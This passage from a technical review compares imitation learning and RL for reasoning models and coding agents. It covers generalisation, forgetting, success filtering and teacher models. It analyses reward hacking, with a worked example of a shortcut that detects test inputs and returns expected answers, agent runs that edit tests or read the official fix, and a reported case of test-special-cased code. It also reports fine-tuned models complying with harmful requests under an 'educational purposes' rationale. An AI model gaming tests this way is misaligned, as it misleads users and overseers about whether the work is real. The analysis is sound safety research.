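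The gains also depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which started out much weaker, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% in competition mathematics after training on the same Countdown data. Ren and colleagues report that weaker models tend to copy the length of the reasoning without the habits that make it useful. This matters for agent research because small student models like those Li and colleagues trained take little compute to experiment on, but their failures may reflect their size more than the training method.

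These experiments compare each student with the same model before SFT. They show that SFT can carry skills into new subjects, which refutes the strong form of the slogan, but they do not show that SFT carries them as far as RL would. The teacher's training also matters here. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1, a model known for having learned to reason through RL.

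### Matching the number of attempts

Hou and colleagues made the fairest comparison so far, after noticing that most studies gave SFT one answer per problem while RL learned from many attempts at each. Their RL run used 17,391 mathematics problems with eight attempts per problem. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics tests, and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of general reasoning, which cover subjects such as science, planning and everyday physical knowledge.

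For SFT, they used demonstrations from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the RL-trained model, an improved version of the student's starting model. They began with one correct answer for each problem the source could solve. They then increased the number of correct attempts to about 39,600, the same number RL had seen. Next, they added about 98,600 attempts with wrong final answers to match the total number of attempts RL had seen, about 138,000.

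| Training | Attempts in the training data | Average on general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

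With one answer per problem, SFT roughly matched RL on mathematics but trailed it on general reasoning. Matching only the correct attempts closed most of the gap, and adding the wrong ones closed the rest, perhaps because most of their steps were sound. The best mixture scored 0.6 points above RL, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues claim that SFT can generalise better than RL, but they note that they didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and the evidence supports a tie.

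Results were similar for a second starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base. RL reached 42.5. SFT reached 42.1 with the RL-trained model's attempts as training data, 39.7 with Qwen3-14B's attempts, and 42.6 with an equal mixture of the two.

So the data that closed the gap came mostly from a model that had already been through RL. This recipe could not have replaced RL, because its first step is to run RL on the same model. Data from the stronger teacher, which is what a developer would normally have, left the student 7 points behind at the full scale. Hou and colleagues suggest that the RL-trained model's answers work better because they are closer to what the student would write. They might also work better because they contain what the model learned through RL. Correct answers from the model before RL would have helped to separate these explanations, because they are close to the student's own answers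 but were not influenced by RL.

One of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro, may also distort the averages. It offers ten choices per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The student trained on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B scored only 1.1%, which suggests that the scoring program often found no readable answer, perhaps because the student's reasoning ran on too long. The RL-trained model scored 45.7% and the untrained one 9.2%. Without MMLU-Pro and a related test, MMLU-Pro+, the RL-trained model averages 44.7 over the remaining ten tests, and the student trained on the small 70/30 mixture averages 44.5. Part of RL's lead may therefore have come from giving answers the scorer could read. The student trained on Qwen3-14B's answers alone averages 41.7 on those ten tests, so it still trails the RL-trained model, but by less.

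### Why more attempts help

Hou and colleagues argue that extra attempts at a problem help because they include rarer methods. They had a language model label the methods in each attempt, such as factoring, symmetry or working modulo a number, and counted 138 in all. One attempt per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, eight attempts per problem covered 132, and the attempts made during RL covered 137.

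A student trained only on attempts that used the common methods used a rare method in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a student trained on the full data. This shows that students use rare methods more, and more successfully, when the data contains them. However, the comparison doesn't include how much the first student's overall score suffered without them.

A small mathematical model makes the idea precise. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer goes with its own clue in the prompt. Suppose a share $p_k$ of the demonstrations for a question use answer $k$. At test time the prompt contains the clue for only one answer, so the student has to know that particular one. When $K$ is large, the probability of a correct answer after SFT behaves like this:

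$$p_k \ge \frac{1}{\log K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{close to } 1, \qquad\qquad p_k \le \frac{1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{at most } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

After RL, it is close to 1 for every answer. SFT strengthens each link between clue and answer in proportion to how often it appears in the demonstrations, so the rare links stay weak. The reward is the same for every correct answer, so RL strengthens all the links equally.

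The proof assumes that RL maximises the exact expected reward, as if the model had tried every possible answer. This favours RL, because a real model that makes eight attempts at a problem seldom tries a rare method. The practical lesson for imitation is that demonstrations should cover many ways of doing a task, including uncommon ones, not just a single teacher's preferred method. Raoof and colleagues' experiments with agents suggest the same, since repeated attempts at the same tasks stopped helping once their student models produced no new variety.

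Studies seem to disagree on whether to train on more distinct examples or repeat fewer examples more often. Hou and colleagues kept the amount of computing fixed and found that fewer distinct attempts, repeated more often, gave worse general reasoning. Ren and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and found the reverse. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000, by 61.7% to 48.0% in competition mathematics and 59.9% to 46.8% in science. The results may differ because the two groups trained on different kinds of text, since a student can easily learn answers from an RL-trained copy of itself in one pass but needs several passes to learn long traces from another model. If so, Hou and colleagues, who made a single pass over the data, may have understated what the stronger teacher's demonstrations could do, though they didn't test this.

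### What SFT makes a model forget

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities, and SFT seems more prone to this than RL. One possible reason is how each method treats tokens the model rarely writes. If the teacher's next token is one the student would write once in ten thousand times, it adds about 9.2 to the imitation loss. SFT therefore pushes hard to make that token likely, which may disturb unrelated behaviour. Under RL, the student would almost never write the token, so no update would reward it. RL mostly strengthens what the model already does, which keeps it closer to its original behaviour.

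According to Lin and colleagues, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that when a model learned new tasks, SFT moved its output probabilities further from the original than RL did and made it forget more. Huan and colleagues likewise found that RL on mathematics tended to help in other fields, while SFT often harmed performance on tasks that don't involve reasoning. Lin and colleagues' own student models still followed changed instructions early in SFT but lost this ability as training went on.

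The content of the demonstrations seems to matter more than how far training moves the student from its starting point. Lin and colleagues tried limiting this drift in two ways, by penalising changes to the model's parameters and by penalising changes to its output probabilities. Both helped students trained on bare answers, but less than varied instructions did, and they could slightly reduce performance on the original task.

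Some forgetting is also temporary, such as the dip in ability that Ren and colleagues found, which more training repaired. But their models started as plain text predictors, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions or to refuse harmful requests reliably, and so had less to forget. Ren and colleagues distinguish keeping old abilities from acquiring new ones, and note that many comparisons of SFT and RL have measured only the first. Developers of coding agents usually start from a finished assistant, so keeping old abilities matters more for them.

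One loss in their experiments didn't reverse. Models trained on mathematics with reasoning became more likely to comply with harmful requests, and sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the material was "for educational purposes" before producing it. The loss was much larger with reasoning traces than without them. The mathematics problems had nothing to do with harmful requests, so this is also generalisation, though an unwelcome kind. This matters to a developer who chooses imitation because people can inspect the demonstrations, since a reader checking 20,000 correct maths solutions would have found nothing wrong.

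RL doesn't always protect other skills either, as the fall in Liu and colleagues' terminal scores under ordinary GRPO suggests.

### From single answers to many steps

Most of this evidence comes from problems where the student reads a question, reasons and gives one answer, so mistakes cannot compound from one action to the next. Only the navigation task and Sokoban involve a series of actions, and both are short. Chu and colleagues report an average route length of ten steps, and Lin and colleagues allow 30 moves per puzzle.

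In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised the share of correct steps under the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%. If errors are independent, that raises the chance of getting ten steps in a row right from about 12% to about 42%. In the version with images, RL raised the share of correct steps from 35.7% to 45.0%. It generalised better on single steps, but the model still couldn't do the task, and Chu and colleagues report that neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

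The navigation and Sokoban tasks rewarded individual actions, not outcomes. The navigation model gained a point for each action that matched an expert's route and lost one for each that didn't. In Sokoban, Lin and colleagues gave a point for each move that matched the expert's. Unlike an outcome reward, both rewards need an expert who knows the right action at every step. The advantage of RL in navigation may therefore come from letting the model practise and be corrected, as in DAgger, rather than from rewarding results. The card game and the mathematics tests did reward the finished answer, but they are single-answer tasks.

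The method that let SFT perform as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics may also work less well for agents. Most of the matched data consisted of failed attempts, and unlike a wrong solution to a maths problem, a failed agent run may consist largely of the repetitive loops that made Lauffer and colleagues' student model worse.

Some evidence from software repair suggests that imitation and RL generalise about equally well. Golubev and colleagues tested their models on newer tasks kept out of training, where imitation and the first stage of RL each added about two thirds to nine tenths as many points as on SWE-bench Verified. However, the newer tasks were still code repairs in the same harness. Raoof and colleagues used held-out benchmarks that covered more varied work, but they did not match the data between the two methods.

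None of the studies here repeats Hou and colleagues' experiment with agents. Researchers would train one model with outcome rewards and another by imitation on an equal number of runs from several sources, including a teacher that has never seen the training tasks. They would then test both on kinds of work that neither had practised, with different tools and longer tasks. This needn't be expensive by the field's standards. At the roughly $0.17 per trajectory that Shen and colleagues paid, 138,000 demonstrations would cost about $23,000, and the RL run would probably cost more.

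## Whether keeping only successful trajectories is itself an outcome reward

Hou and colleagues' student models needed wrong answers in their training data to match RL on general reasoning, but most developers of coding agents discard failed runs. According to Together AI's comparison of open datasets, Nebius kept 32,161 of 67,074 trajectories, and SWE-smith's developers kept 21,513 of 49,897. The filter usually relies on the same tests that set the reward in RL, so someone who chooses imitation to avoid outcome rewards has to decide whether the filter is itself an outcome reward.

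### The filter and the reward give the same update

Take a model that trains on its own runs. RL changes the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward $J(\theta)$ fastest, which is its gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The text that the harness returns drops out, because $\theta$ has no effect on how the environment responds to a given action. If $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failed runs contribute nothing, and each successful run contributes the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. The imitation loss on a run is that same log-probability with a minus sign. An estimate from $N$ runs is therefore

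$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,R(\tau_i)=1}\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where $L_i$ is the imitation loss on run $i$. Moving up the reward is the same as moving down the imitation loss on the successful runs. Two of the four attempts at the Django bug passed, for example. RL with no baseline gives each of them a weight of 1/4, while SFT that averages over the two kept runs gives each a weight of 1/2. The updates point the same way, and the developer can remove the difference in size by halving the learning rate.

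The equality holds only for the parameters that produced the runs. After one update, RL has the slightly changed model attempt the tasks again, while SFT keeps training on the old runs. Full RL mainly adds this repetition on fresh rollouts.

RL algorithms also usually subtract a baseline, such as the group average in GRPO, which gives failed attempts a negative weight. Even without a baseline, making successful attempts more likely makes failed ones less likely, because a model's probabilities add up to 1. The baseline's contribution averages out to zero over many attempts, so it mainly makes the update estimated from a few attempts much less noisy.

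### A worked example

Suppose a model uses approach A in 90% of its attempts and succeeds in 20% of those. In the other 10% it uses approach B and succeeds in 80% of those. Successes with A then make up 18% of all attempts and successes with B make up 8%, so the model succeeds in 26% overall. B accounts for 8 of every 26 successes, or 31%.

The developer now trains the model on its successful runs until it chooses A and B as often as they appear in those runs. If each approach still works as often as before, the model succeeds in 0.69 × 20% + 0.31 × 80%, or 38%, of its attempts. If the developer collects new runs, filters them and trains again, the success rate rises to 58%. Each round multiplies the odds of B against A by four, because B succeeds four times as often, so the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 to 16:9. Golubev and colleagues ran one such round in their imitation stage.

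Suppose instead that B is a shortcut. The model writes code that recognises the inputs used in the tests and returns the expected answers, and this passes 80% of the time without fixing anything. None of the arithmetic for the tests changes:

| Training so far | Attempts that use B | Attempts that pass the tests | Bugs really fixed, if B is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 26% | 18% |
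| One round | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| Two rounds | 64% | 58% | 7% |
| Three rounds | 88% | 73% | 2% |

Filtering for success strengthens a shortcut as much as a legitimate method with the same pass rate. Developers who know of a shortcut can screen for it separately. For *Open-SWE-Traces*, a collection of 207,489 software-repair runs from Nvidia, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) discarded runs that edited the tests. They also used a program to check every shell command for attempts to read the official fix from the project's history. The same screening would work on RL rollouts, so it doesn't protect filtered imitation any more than it would protect RL.

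### When another model made the runs

The equality fails if the runs come from a separate teacher, because the policy gradient is an average over the student's own runs. The filter then selects among the teacher's habits. A student that fits the filtered data perfectly behaves as the teacher does when the teacher succeeds:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_E(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's success rate. If the teacher has the habits in the example, the student ends up using B 31% of the time. The share doesn't rise to 64% because the student's own attempts never enter the data.

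By the same formula, filtering makes successful runs $1/p$ times as common in the data, where $p$ is the pass rate. Together AI's teacher passed 60% of the time, which gives a factor of 1.7, and the factors for the Nebius and SWE-smith datasets are 2.1 and 2.3. A shortcut that appeared in 1% of Together AI's raw runs could therefore make up at most 1.7% of the filtered ones. Golubev and colleagues kept only 9% of their model's runs, a factor of 11. The factor also varies by task. It is 10 on a task that the teacher solves once in ten attempts, and hard tasks may be the ones where a shortcut is most often the only way to pass.

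*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses results for both filtering and RL in one pipeline. Its agent works on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and can submit many solutions in a run of up to 12 hours. For the SFT stage, the researchers keep teacher runs whose submissions score above a threshold. If the scores later drop too far below the run's best, they cut the run off at the best submission. For example, a run that peaked at its third submission and got worse until its sixth would be cut after the third. The student never trains on the decline, but SFT doesn't penalise it for a similar decline of its own.

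In the RL stage the agent does the work itself, and each stretch of actions leading up to an experiment's result gets a weight based on that result:

- −1 if the agent's own actions caused an error
- −0.6 if there was no such error but also nothing to score
- −0.4 for a valid submission below medal standard
- 1 for a bronze or silver medal
- 2 for a gold medal

A valid submission also gains 0.2 if it is better than the previous one and loses 0.2 if it is worse. SFT and RL together raised the agent's medal rate on 22 test competitions from 37.9% to 72.7%. Both stages depend on the same scores, but only RL keeps collecting new behaviour and makes some of it less likely.

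### What is lost without the filter

If the filter counts as an outcome reward, a developer who wants to avoid outcome rewards has to train on failures too. Three experiments suggest that this has little downside, though the evidence from each is incomplete in a different way.

Shen and colleagues varied how much the teacher's two patches had to overlap, from not at all (unverified data) to completely (hard-verified data), using up to 7,400 trajectories. Scores on SWE-bench Verified stayed within 2.9 points of each other at every level. The researchers conclude that unverified data does as well as verified data, but they had few runs per condition, and their test for a difference gave p = 0.066, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. There could still be a real effect of two or three points. The check also never involved running tests, so the result is weak evidence about a filter based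 on passing them.

Ahmad and colleagues did filter by tests. They trained the same 30-billion-parameter model once on successful runs only and once on everything:

| Benchmark and mode | Successful runs only | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with reasoning | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, without reasoning | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, with reasoning | 40.5% | 47.6% |
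| SWE-bench Multilingual, without reasoning | 49.6% | 57.1% |

They suggest that failed runs teach the model to handle complicated situations. But only 65,244 of the runs had succeeded, so the full set was about three times as large as the successful set, and the extra volume might explain the whole gain. "All runs" is also not quite accurate, since they had already removed runs that hit the step limit, produced an empty patch or repeatedly misused tools. The comparison is still the relevant one for a developer with a fixed budget, because dropping the filter makes the extra data available.

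*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) compared training sets of the same size. Han trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 or 1,000 of Nebius's 67,074 trajectories, drawn either at random from the whole collection or only from its 32,161 successes. A model of this size solves about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, too few tasks to compare methods, so Han measured how well each trained model predicted the teacher's text in 200 held-out runs. With 500 training runs, the loss was 0.4786 for successes only and 0.4737 for the random selection, where lower is better. With 1,000, it was 0.4175 and 0.4140. These differences are about 1% and well within what chance could produce, while doubling the data cut the loss by about 13%.

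This measure can't settle the question, however, because a student scores higher the more it resembles the teacher, while a success filter is meant to make the student better than the teacher's average. Han checked the measure on four models by comparing their first actions with the teacher's. The rankings agreed, but that check also tests resemblance.

None of the three experiments combines filtering by tests, matching the amount of data, and counting solved tasks. Hou and colleagues came closer, but only with single-answer problems.

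The filter also discards every task the teacher always fails, which can be most of them. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-480B never produced a passing patch on 70.2% of the tasks in SWE-Gym.

### Choosing steps by how the agent worked

The paper's main complaint is about the runs that pass. Imitation trains the student on every step, including unsupported guesses and repeated searches, even when the final patch passes. Of the Qwen3-Coder-480B runs that passed the filter, 7.6% used all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally. About 7% of file views in these runs showed content the agent had already seen.

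The proposed remedy, called P2T, uses the developers' real fix to judge each step:

1. A language model turns the fix into a list of facts and milestones that anyone would need to reach it, in order. For the Django bug, these might be that two classes contain a pattern ending in `$`, that `$` allows a final line break, a plan, the edit itself and a test run.
2. The teacher, which can't see the fix, writes several possible continuations of ten steps each.
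3. The system may rewrite one step in a continuation to steer it toward the next item on the list. It rejects the rewrite if it mentions a file or function that hasn't yet appeared in the run, or makes a claim the run doesn't support.
4. It chooses the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps the first half, and repeats from there.

A 32-billion-parameter student scored 39.6% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on ordinary successful runs, 42.4% when trained on the same number of P2T runs, and 50.4% when trained on all the P2T runs. The 2.8-point gain at equal numbers is the fair test of whether better steps help. It could be chance, but with equal numbers of runs, students trained on P2T data scored higher in all eight combinations of student, teacher and benchmark, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. The larger gain came from adding tasks, including ones the teacher couldn't solve unaided.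 Removing the check on unsupported steps lowered the score from 50.4% to 43.2%, which supports the claim that students learn bad steps as readily as good ones.

P2T still selects by outcome. It discards any finished run that fails the tests, and it relies on the correct answer throughout.

In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) score runs using seven measures that a program can compute from the log, such as whether the agent works on fewer files as it goes, whether its next action matches its stated intention, and whether it tries something different after an error. The score doesn't require tests, a reference fix or a language model as judge. In one pair of successful runs on the same task, the higher-scoring run took 36 steps, while the other took 73 and the agent had to interrupt or kill many commands.

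They took the successful runs in Together AI's collection that were short enough to fit their limit, and trained on the 1,024 with the highest scores, the 1,024 with the lowest, or 1,024 chosen at random. They report that the top group gave the best student. But they had chosen the measures behind these scores by comparing a passing run with a failing run on the same task, and kept a measure only if the passing run scored higher more than half the time. Ranking runs this way therefore partly ranks them by how likely they were to pass. In the collection as a whole, the pass rate rises from 54.1% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 86.9% in the highest. The method also favours short runs, with an average of 34 steps in the top group and 53 in the bottom group. That makes it a poor fit for long tasks, and it fits poorly with Raoof and colleagues' finding that students learned more when very short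 runs were left out.

### Checking SWE-Prime's claim

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, make the boldest claim for process selection, that a well-chosen tenth of the successful runs trains a better agent than all of them. They started with the same 32,161 Nebius successes that Han used. Their first stage gives each run five marks between 0 and 1:

- whether the agent looked at the code before its first edit and tested after its last
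- how reliably its tool calls worked compared with other runs
- whether it avoided making the same call twice in a row
- whether it avoided finding the official fix in the project's history
- whether its patch was no larger than the official one

They average the marks and keep the best runs from each group of similar bug reports. In the second stage, a language model divides each run into stretches of related steps and rates each stretch from 0 to 10. The student receives the whole run as input but trains only on stretches rated 7 or higher.

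| Student and benchmark | All successes | Random 10% | Best 10% of runs | Best 10%, good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Verified | 36.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, Pro | 16.83% | 9.17% | 17.10% | 18.88% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | 41.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | 24.62% | 10.81% | 22.98% | 26.95% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 51.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 53.2% |
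| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro | 31.05% | 27.22% | 30.92% | 34.75% |

The full method wins all six comparisons, so the claim holds on these results. The headline gain of 24.2% is relative and comes from one model on one benchmark, where the score rose by 10 points. The other five gains are between 2 and 4 points. Choosing whole runs was not enough, because without the second stage the selected tenth did worse than the full set in four of the six cases. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring weak steps. Zheng and colleagues didn't try that on all 32,161 runs, where it might have worked even better.

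They also chose the 10% share and the threshold of 7 by trying several values on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which makes that row less reliable. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 lowered the score from 53.2% to 49.6%. They did not use the other models or SWE-bench Pro to choose these values, so the gains there are better evidence.

The method's protection against shortcuts is weaker than it looks. A run that reads the official fix loses only one mark in five, and if it copies the fix, it gets full marks for the patch because the patch is exactly the right size. It can still score 0.8, higher than an honest run that repeated a command and edited too many files. The rater in the second stage may catch it, since the rater also looks for risky behaviour.

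SWE-Prime, P2T and the log-based score all draw on runs that passed the tests. A developer who rejects outcome filtering would need to choose steps by process from a mix of successful and failed runs, and nobody has shown that this works.

### What a rule against outcome rewards would have to cover

A company that promises not to use outcome-rewarded RL could still have its model attempt 10,000 tasks, train it on the successes, and repeat this every week. Each round would be an RL update with a large step, so the promise would mean very little. A meaningful rule has to state whether it covers selecting runs by their results as well as rewarding them, whose runs it covers, and how many rounds it allows.

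On a strict reading, any use of results to choose training data counts as an outcome reward. It favours shortcuts just as rewarding outcomes does, and a flat ban is easier to enforce than a limit on rounds. The ban also seems to do little harm so far, since none of the three experiments found a clear loss from dropping the filter. But it is hard to decide where the ban should stop. It would have to exclude Li, Liu and colleagues' log-based score, because results determined which measures went into it. It would arguably also exclude Zheng and colleagues' choice of threshold, and even any choice between two models based on a performance test.

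On a lenient reading, a developer may filter another model's runs once. The selection is limited, and the student model can't search for new ways to pass, because it never acts during training. People can also inspect the data before training, though they could read only a sample. By Han's count, the successful Nebius runs average about 47,000 tokens, which makes roughly 1.5 billion tokens in total.

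The lenient reading is reasonable if the rule also bans training on filtered runs from the student or from any model trained from it. Otherwise a developer could make each student the next teacher, and three such rounds would multiply the odds of the shortcut by 64 in the example above. The rule should also require the developer to publish the teacher's pass rate, which shows how strongly the filter selected. The strict reading is safer for tasks that take hours, where shortcuts are hardest to spot, but the experiments suggesting that it has little downside all used much shorter tasks.

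## Where the demonstrations come from

Almost all published demonstrations come from language models. Together AI compared six open collections of coding-agent runs, all produced by language models: two by Claude models, two by Qwen3-Coder-480B, one by GLM-4.6, and one by a model built on DeepSeek-V3.1. If the developers of these models used outcome rewards, an agent trained only to imitate the runs, without filtering for success, still gets part of its skill from those rewards.

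### What trained the teachers

Most of the developers say they used RL. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University say they applied it after pre-training, along with other methods. SERA's cheaper runs came from GLM-4.5-Air, the compact model in that release. GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 are successors to GLM-4.5. Alibaba's Qwen team said it trained Qwen3-Coder-480B with RL on multi-step software tasks, running 20,000 environments in parallel. MiniMax said it used large-scale RL, partly on software tasks, to train M1, the predecessor of MiniMax-M2.

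*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu et al., 2026) uses demonstrations from two closed models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. OpenAI says it trains the GPT-5 reasoning models with RL. Anthropic has said it also used RL to train an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and blamed reward hacking during that training for the model's tendency to write code that works only for the test cases.

| Student | Teacher | Runs in the training data | Does the teacher's developer report RL? |
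|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master-32B | MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 | 12,567 listed | Yes, for an earlier version of each |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | Yes, for GLM-4.5 |
| SERA-32B | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | Yes, for GLM-4.5 |
| CoderForge-Preview | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | Yes |
| SWE-Hero-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 313,000 | Yes |
| SWE-Star-32B | Devstral-2-Small | about 100,000 | Unclear |
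| SWE-Next-14B | Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini | 3,693 | Yes for GPT-5-mini, and for an earlier Claude model |

"RL" can mean training on human ratings as well as on outcome rewards, but the Qwen and MiniMax accounts concern software tasks, where the usual reward is a test result. Devstral-2-Small is the only entry that remains unclear, because LogicStar doesn't discuss how Mistral trained it.

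Outcome rewards can also affect a student through its starting model. SERA-32B, CoderForge-Preview and OpenThinkerAgent-32B all began as Qwen3-32B, which the Qwen team had already trained with RL on reasoning problems. Raoof and colleagues started every run from the Qwen3 family and acknowledge that they can't say how much of the final performance came from the starting model. SWE-Master, SWE-Hero and SWE-Star began from the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba released before it published any reasoning model trained with RL.

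Models other than the teacher also help prepare the data. Raoof and colleagues selected tasks with GPT-5's help and used the length of GPT-5-nano's answers to decide how many times the teacher should attempt each task in the final dataset. Liang and colleagues had a language model write the bug reports for their tasks. A developer who wanted no trace of outcome rewards would have to replace these models as well as the teacher.

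### One student, four sets of demonstrations

It is hard to say how much the teachers matter, because few projects change only the teacher. The results table in Song and colleagues' paper allows a rough comparison of six agents that began as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and had only imitation training. The table below covers four of them. The other two, Skywork-SWE-32B and SWE-Compressor, scored 38.0% and 57.6%.

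| Agent | Teacher | Runs | Harness | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym-32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 491 | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym-32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,231 | R2E-Gym | 34.4% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 5,000 | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
| SWE-Master-32B (before RL) | MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 | 12,567 | R2E-Gym | 57.8% |

The scores rise as the teachers get newer, but the number of runs also rises, by a factor of about 26 from top to bottom. Between SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, the score rose by about 5 points for each doubling of the data. At that rate, 12,567 runs would have brought the student to about 44%, which leaves 13 or 14 points of SWE-Master's score to be explained by other factors. This estimate is crude, because SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym differed in more than the number of runs.

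The teacher is only one possible explanation for those points. Song and colleagues trained on runs of up to 80,000 tokens, while Together AI's comparison lists 20,000 for the R2E-Gym data and 32,768 for the SWE-smith data behind SWE-agent-LM. SERA-32B gained almost 5 points just from reading 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000 during the test. Song and colleagues also gained 3.6 points by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. Run length and task difficulty together could explain more than half of the remaining points.

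Differences in harness are a smaller concern for R2E-Gym and SWE-Master, which used versions of the same one. But Song and colleagues copied the other projects' scores from those projects' papers and didn't rerun the agents. When Lauffer and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM themselves, it scored about 4 points below its published result.

How a team prepares the runs can matter as much as who produced them. LogicStar used the same starting model as SWE-agent-LM, the same family of tasks, and a teacher it considers about as strong as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its student reached about 40% after training on 800 runs, where SWE-agent-LM had needed about 5,000. LogicStar cut each long run into pieces of 32,000 tokens and hid tool output from earlier pieces, so that the student trained on text like what it would see in use. LogicStar's own trials suggested that the teacher's strength is secondary at this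 early stage.

Liang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student scored 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified, against 14.4% for a student of the same size trained on the R2E-Gym runs, which came from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To check whether their newer teachers explained the gap, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce runs for both recipes and trained one student on 400 successful runs from each. These students scored 8.2% and 7.8%, a difference of two tasks in 500. On SWE-bench Lite, the difference was five tasks in 300.

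They conclude that their gains do not come from a stronger teacher, but the experiment doesn't support that, because both differences are well within what chance could produce. Most of the original 3-point advantage disappeared when the teacher was held fixed. The newer teachers may have produced that advantage, or 400 runs may be too few to show any difference between the recipes.

### The strongest agent can be a poor teacher

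Raoof and colleagues made the most direct comparison of demonstration sources. They had five models attempt the same mix of tasks, collected 10,000 runs from each, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each model's runs. The scores below are for the trained copies.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Easier terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
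| GLM-4.7 | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 18.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 11.9% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on these benchmarks, but its student did worst on all three, trailing GLM-4.7's student by 5 to 7 points. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, although these errors come from repeating the tests and not the training.

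Which teacher ranks first depends on how the benchmarks are averaged. Raoof and colleagues call GLM-4.7 the best because it comes first when each benchmark counts equally after rescaling, but Kimi K2.5 comes first in the plain average. On the software tasks, the students of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 beat GLM-4.7's student by 5 points, and each newer GLM version produced a better student than the last. A stronger teacher may therefore still be the better choice for software repair, though GPT-5.3-Codex is an exception.

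Shen and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4.5-Air have similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, but GLM-4.5-Air was a much better teacher. The researchers suspect that its longer, more elaborate reasoning is part of the cause. Their student's score dropped sharply when they deleted the reasoning, which supports this explanation.

Hidden reasoning may also have hurt GPT-5.3-Codex's student. OpenAI gives its customers summaries of its models' reasoning, not the full text, so the runs probably contained only the short explanations that the model wrote beside its commands. Suppose the teacher in situation $s$ writes some reasoning $z$ and then takes an action $a$. Someone who can't see the reasoning observes only

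$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \sum_{z} \pi_E(z \mid s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s, z)$$

If the run includes the reasoning, the student can learn the two factors on the right separately. On the Django bug, it learns to write that `$` also matches just before a final line break, which makes the edit to `\Z` easy to predict. Without the reasoning, the student has to get from the pattern to `\Z` in one step, which a small model may not manage even if it could have followed the argument.

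Raoof and colleagues didn't test this, and other explanations are possible. GPT-5.3-Codex worked in a harness other than the one OpenAI builds for it. It may also have solved tasks in fewer steps, and in the same project students learned less from short runs. Hou and colleagues' results with mathematics suggest that a student learns best from text close to what it would write itself. A closed model's terse style may be further from Qwen3-8B's than GLM-4.7's is.

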